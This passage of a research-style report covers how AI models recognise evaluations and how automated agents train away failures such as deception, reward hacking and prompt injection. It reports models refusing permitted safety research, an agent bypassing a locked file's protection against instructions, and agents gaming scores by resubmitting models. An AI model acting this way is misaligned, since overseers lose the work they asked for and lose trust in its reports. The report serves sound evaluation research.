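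This shows that an auditor can simulate routine coding convincingly. But when the researchers used the same set-up to offer models a chance to sabotage safety research, every model they tested judged those sessions more test-like than real sessions, often citing the high stakes.

In the tests, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. This behaviour, at least, wasn't confined to tests, since Sonnet 4.5 also refused two genuine requests from the Institute's researchers, including one to format descriptions of the test scenarios.

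Newer models are harder to fool. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the target model criticise each message the auditor planned to send and choose the most realistic revision. The win rate rose from 10% to 26% with Sonnet 4.6 as the target, but only from 2% to 7% with Opus 4.8. They treat how often a model says unprompted that it is being tested as a lower bound on how often it recognises tests, and its ability to identify a test when asked as closer to an upper bound. A developer who reports only one of these measures omits most of the uncertainty.

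The more realistic tests also changed what the models did. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm that came up gradually in routine work, whereas it had refused when the harm was obvious in the original tests. GPT-5.5 scored better, largely because the new tests left out the extreme provocations that had led it to take drastic action. The revisions changed the content of the scenarios as well as their realism, so the models' ability to recognize a test may not explain either result.

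Continuing a real conversation may work better than inventing one. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions short and had an auditor continue them for up to three exchanges. Their judge preferred these to other real sessions 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for Petri tests written from scratch. The continuations still exposed bad behaviour. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 sometimes bypassed the protection on a locked file despite written instructions not to. Win rates from different studies aren't directly comparable because some judges are much better than others at spotting tests.

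### Training against ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that training on known failures can carry over. In this Anthropic project, AI agents looked for ways to train faults out of small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a method and train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. It then received scores on three to five public benchmarks, without seeing the test questions. If a model scored *s*<sub>0</sub> on a benchmark before training and *s* afterwards, with 1 as a perfect score, the method had closed this share of the gap:

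$$c=\frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0}$$

The overall score was the geometric mean of *c* across the benchmarks. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third would score 32%, compared with an ordinary average of 55%. A method scored zero if it failed to improve the result on even one benchmark. This gave the agents a reason to fix the failure itself rather than just one test of it. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

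The table shows the best result for each failure. The researchers later tried a leading method on a second model, and the last column gives that model's size relative to the first.

| Failure | Gap closed | Size of second model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the real goal) | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 1.8× |
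| Social bias | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination (claims the source doesn't support) | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 2× |

Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 56% mainly trained the model to imitate good answers. Another 28% used preference optimisation, as AdvGame did. The rules banned copying from a stronger model, so most methods used the small model's own answers.

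A small model may know that Canberra is the capital of Australia but say Sydney if the user offers a tip or if the prompt has already called Sydney the capital. The best method for reducing this kind of deception trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave without pressure. It also used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so the model couldn't do well by contradicting everything it read or by reacting to the wording. Similar pairs might help stop a policy from relying on the telltale signs of a simulated user.

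For sycophancy, the training objective mattered more than the data. Imitation alone closed at most 6.0% of the gap. Adding self-distillation, in which a model learns from the word probabilities of a copy of itself, raised this to 18.7%, and unrestricted methods reached 26.4%.

### Hidden benchmarks, larger models and Petri

Each failure also had a benchmark that the agents never saw. For prompt injection, the hidden benchmark tested a model as it used tools, while the visible ones used simpler text attacks. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Leading methods also worked when the researchers used them to train the larger models. A training recipe can therefore work on more than one model, but these results don't show that a trained model keeps its good behaviour through later training.

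Petri was the most independent test in the main experiments, because nobody had used its scores to choose a method. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns, but the size of the improvement varied. On a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst, the prompt-injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1 in three-turn conversations. The deception score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, although training had closed 82% of the gap on the deception benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception rankings scored 5.4, about the same as the top-ranked method, so the top method's extra gains on the benchmarks may have been specific to those benchmarks.

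Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge in these conversations, so its blind spots could have affected both roles. The trained models are also probably too small to recognise tests as well as the strongest models do.

Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 training ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. It closed 67% of the gap on jailbreaks, compared with 10% for the best human idea, and 26% on sycophancy, compared with 12%. The comparison was uneven, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning automated method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. When Chen and colleagues gave new groups of agents a human idea to start from, those groups did no better than groups that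 chose their own.

### Where the training failed to carry over

Training aimed at a single benchmark barely transferred to others. One group of agents worked on only one prompt-injection benchmark and closed 70.9% of the gap there. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). The researchers repeated the experiment with three jailbreak benchmarks, and each group's winner improved on its own benchmark but showed almost no average change on the rest.

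Over-refusal was the easiest way to raise a safety score. In a separate week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, agents tried to fix ten problems at once. The best acceptable method scored 21.6, while a method the researchers rejected for over-refusal scored 48.0. On a 72-billion-parameter model, twelve rejected methods outscored the winner, and all twelve over-refused.

The models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten main experiments, even where the methods succeeded. In half of the experiments, the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within its margin of error, but the fact that scores fell every time suggests real damage. The check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

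Results from small models may also not hold for commercial ones. In an earlier experiment, nine Claude agents outperformed human researchers on a different alignment problem, but The Decoder reports that the effect disappeared when Anthropic tried the winning method on its production models.

Chen and colleagues had more success with an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Training it on about 2,400 examples created by Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on a Petri test, compared with 72% for the released model. But the search used the same test to choose among more than 50 attempts, so the 65% is not a held-out result. The result shows that training can improve a frontier model's Petri scores, but not that the improvement extends beyond Petri.

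### What this means for reinforcement learning

These results support reinforcement learning against simulated users only indirectly. Few of the automated researchers' methods used it, because each had only half an hour on one processor. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Training on a fixed set of chosen answers avoids a major risk of reinforcement learning, which is that the model can search for replies that exploit the judge or the simulated user.

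The agents' search for methods more closely resembles reinforcement learning, because they tried something, received a score and built on whatever scored well. They ran into familiar problems, including narrow gains from a narrow target and higher scores for refusing more. In 2.4% of attempts the agents cheated, usually by resubmitting the same model and hoping to score better by chance. Using several benchmarks and rejecting methods that over-refused mostly controlled these problems. Both remedies should also be useful in reinforcement learning.

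The anti-scheming training of o3 is more direct evidence, because it ended with reinforcement learning and its benefits largely survived further training on programming. But the anti-scheming training used written scenarios rather than a simulated user who adapted to the model.

### A test that training has not shaped

A developer can find out what a policy has learned by changing the user model and the scenarios separately, and then together.

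| | User model from training | New user model |
|---|---|---|
| **Scenarios from training** | Repeats the training measurement | Tests reliance on one simulator's habits |
| **New kinds of scenario** | Tests whether the lesson was too narrow | Tests both, and comes closest to real use |

If the policy does worse only when the user model changes, it has probably learned to exploit or recognise one simulated user, as the low-temperature agent in LOGIGEN may have done. If it does worse only in new scenarios, it has probably overfitted to the training scenarios. The new user model should behave differently from the old one. Most general-purpose models are too cooperative, so one trained on human conversations would be a good choice. The judge should change too, for the same reason.

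As with SIM-VAIL's profiles, the developer should keep whole types of user or goal out of training. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 300 conversations without a failure for each type of user. The developer should also leave some scenarios unused until it has chosen the final version. If the scores on those scenarios lead to more changes, the next version needs new scenarios.

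Real transcripts can make the test more realistic and help measure its realism. With permission, a test could start from a real conversation with someone in distress and have a simulated user continue it, as Lim and Neo did with coding sessions. A judge should compare the result with real conversations between a model and similarly distressed people, because almost any crisis looks artificial next to routine programming. The judge should also compare those real conversations with one another to establish the win rate for a perfect simulation. If the test's win rate is well below that, the model may have recognised the test, even if it never said so.
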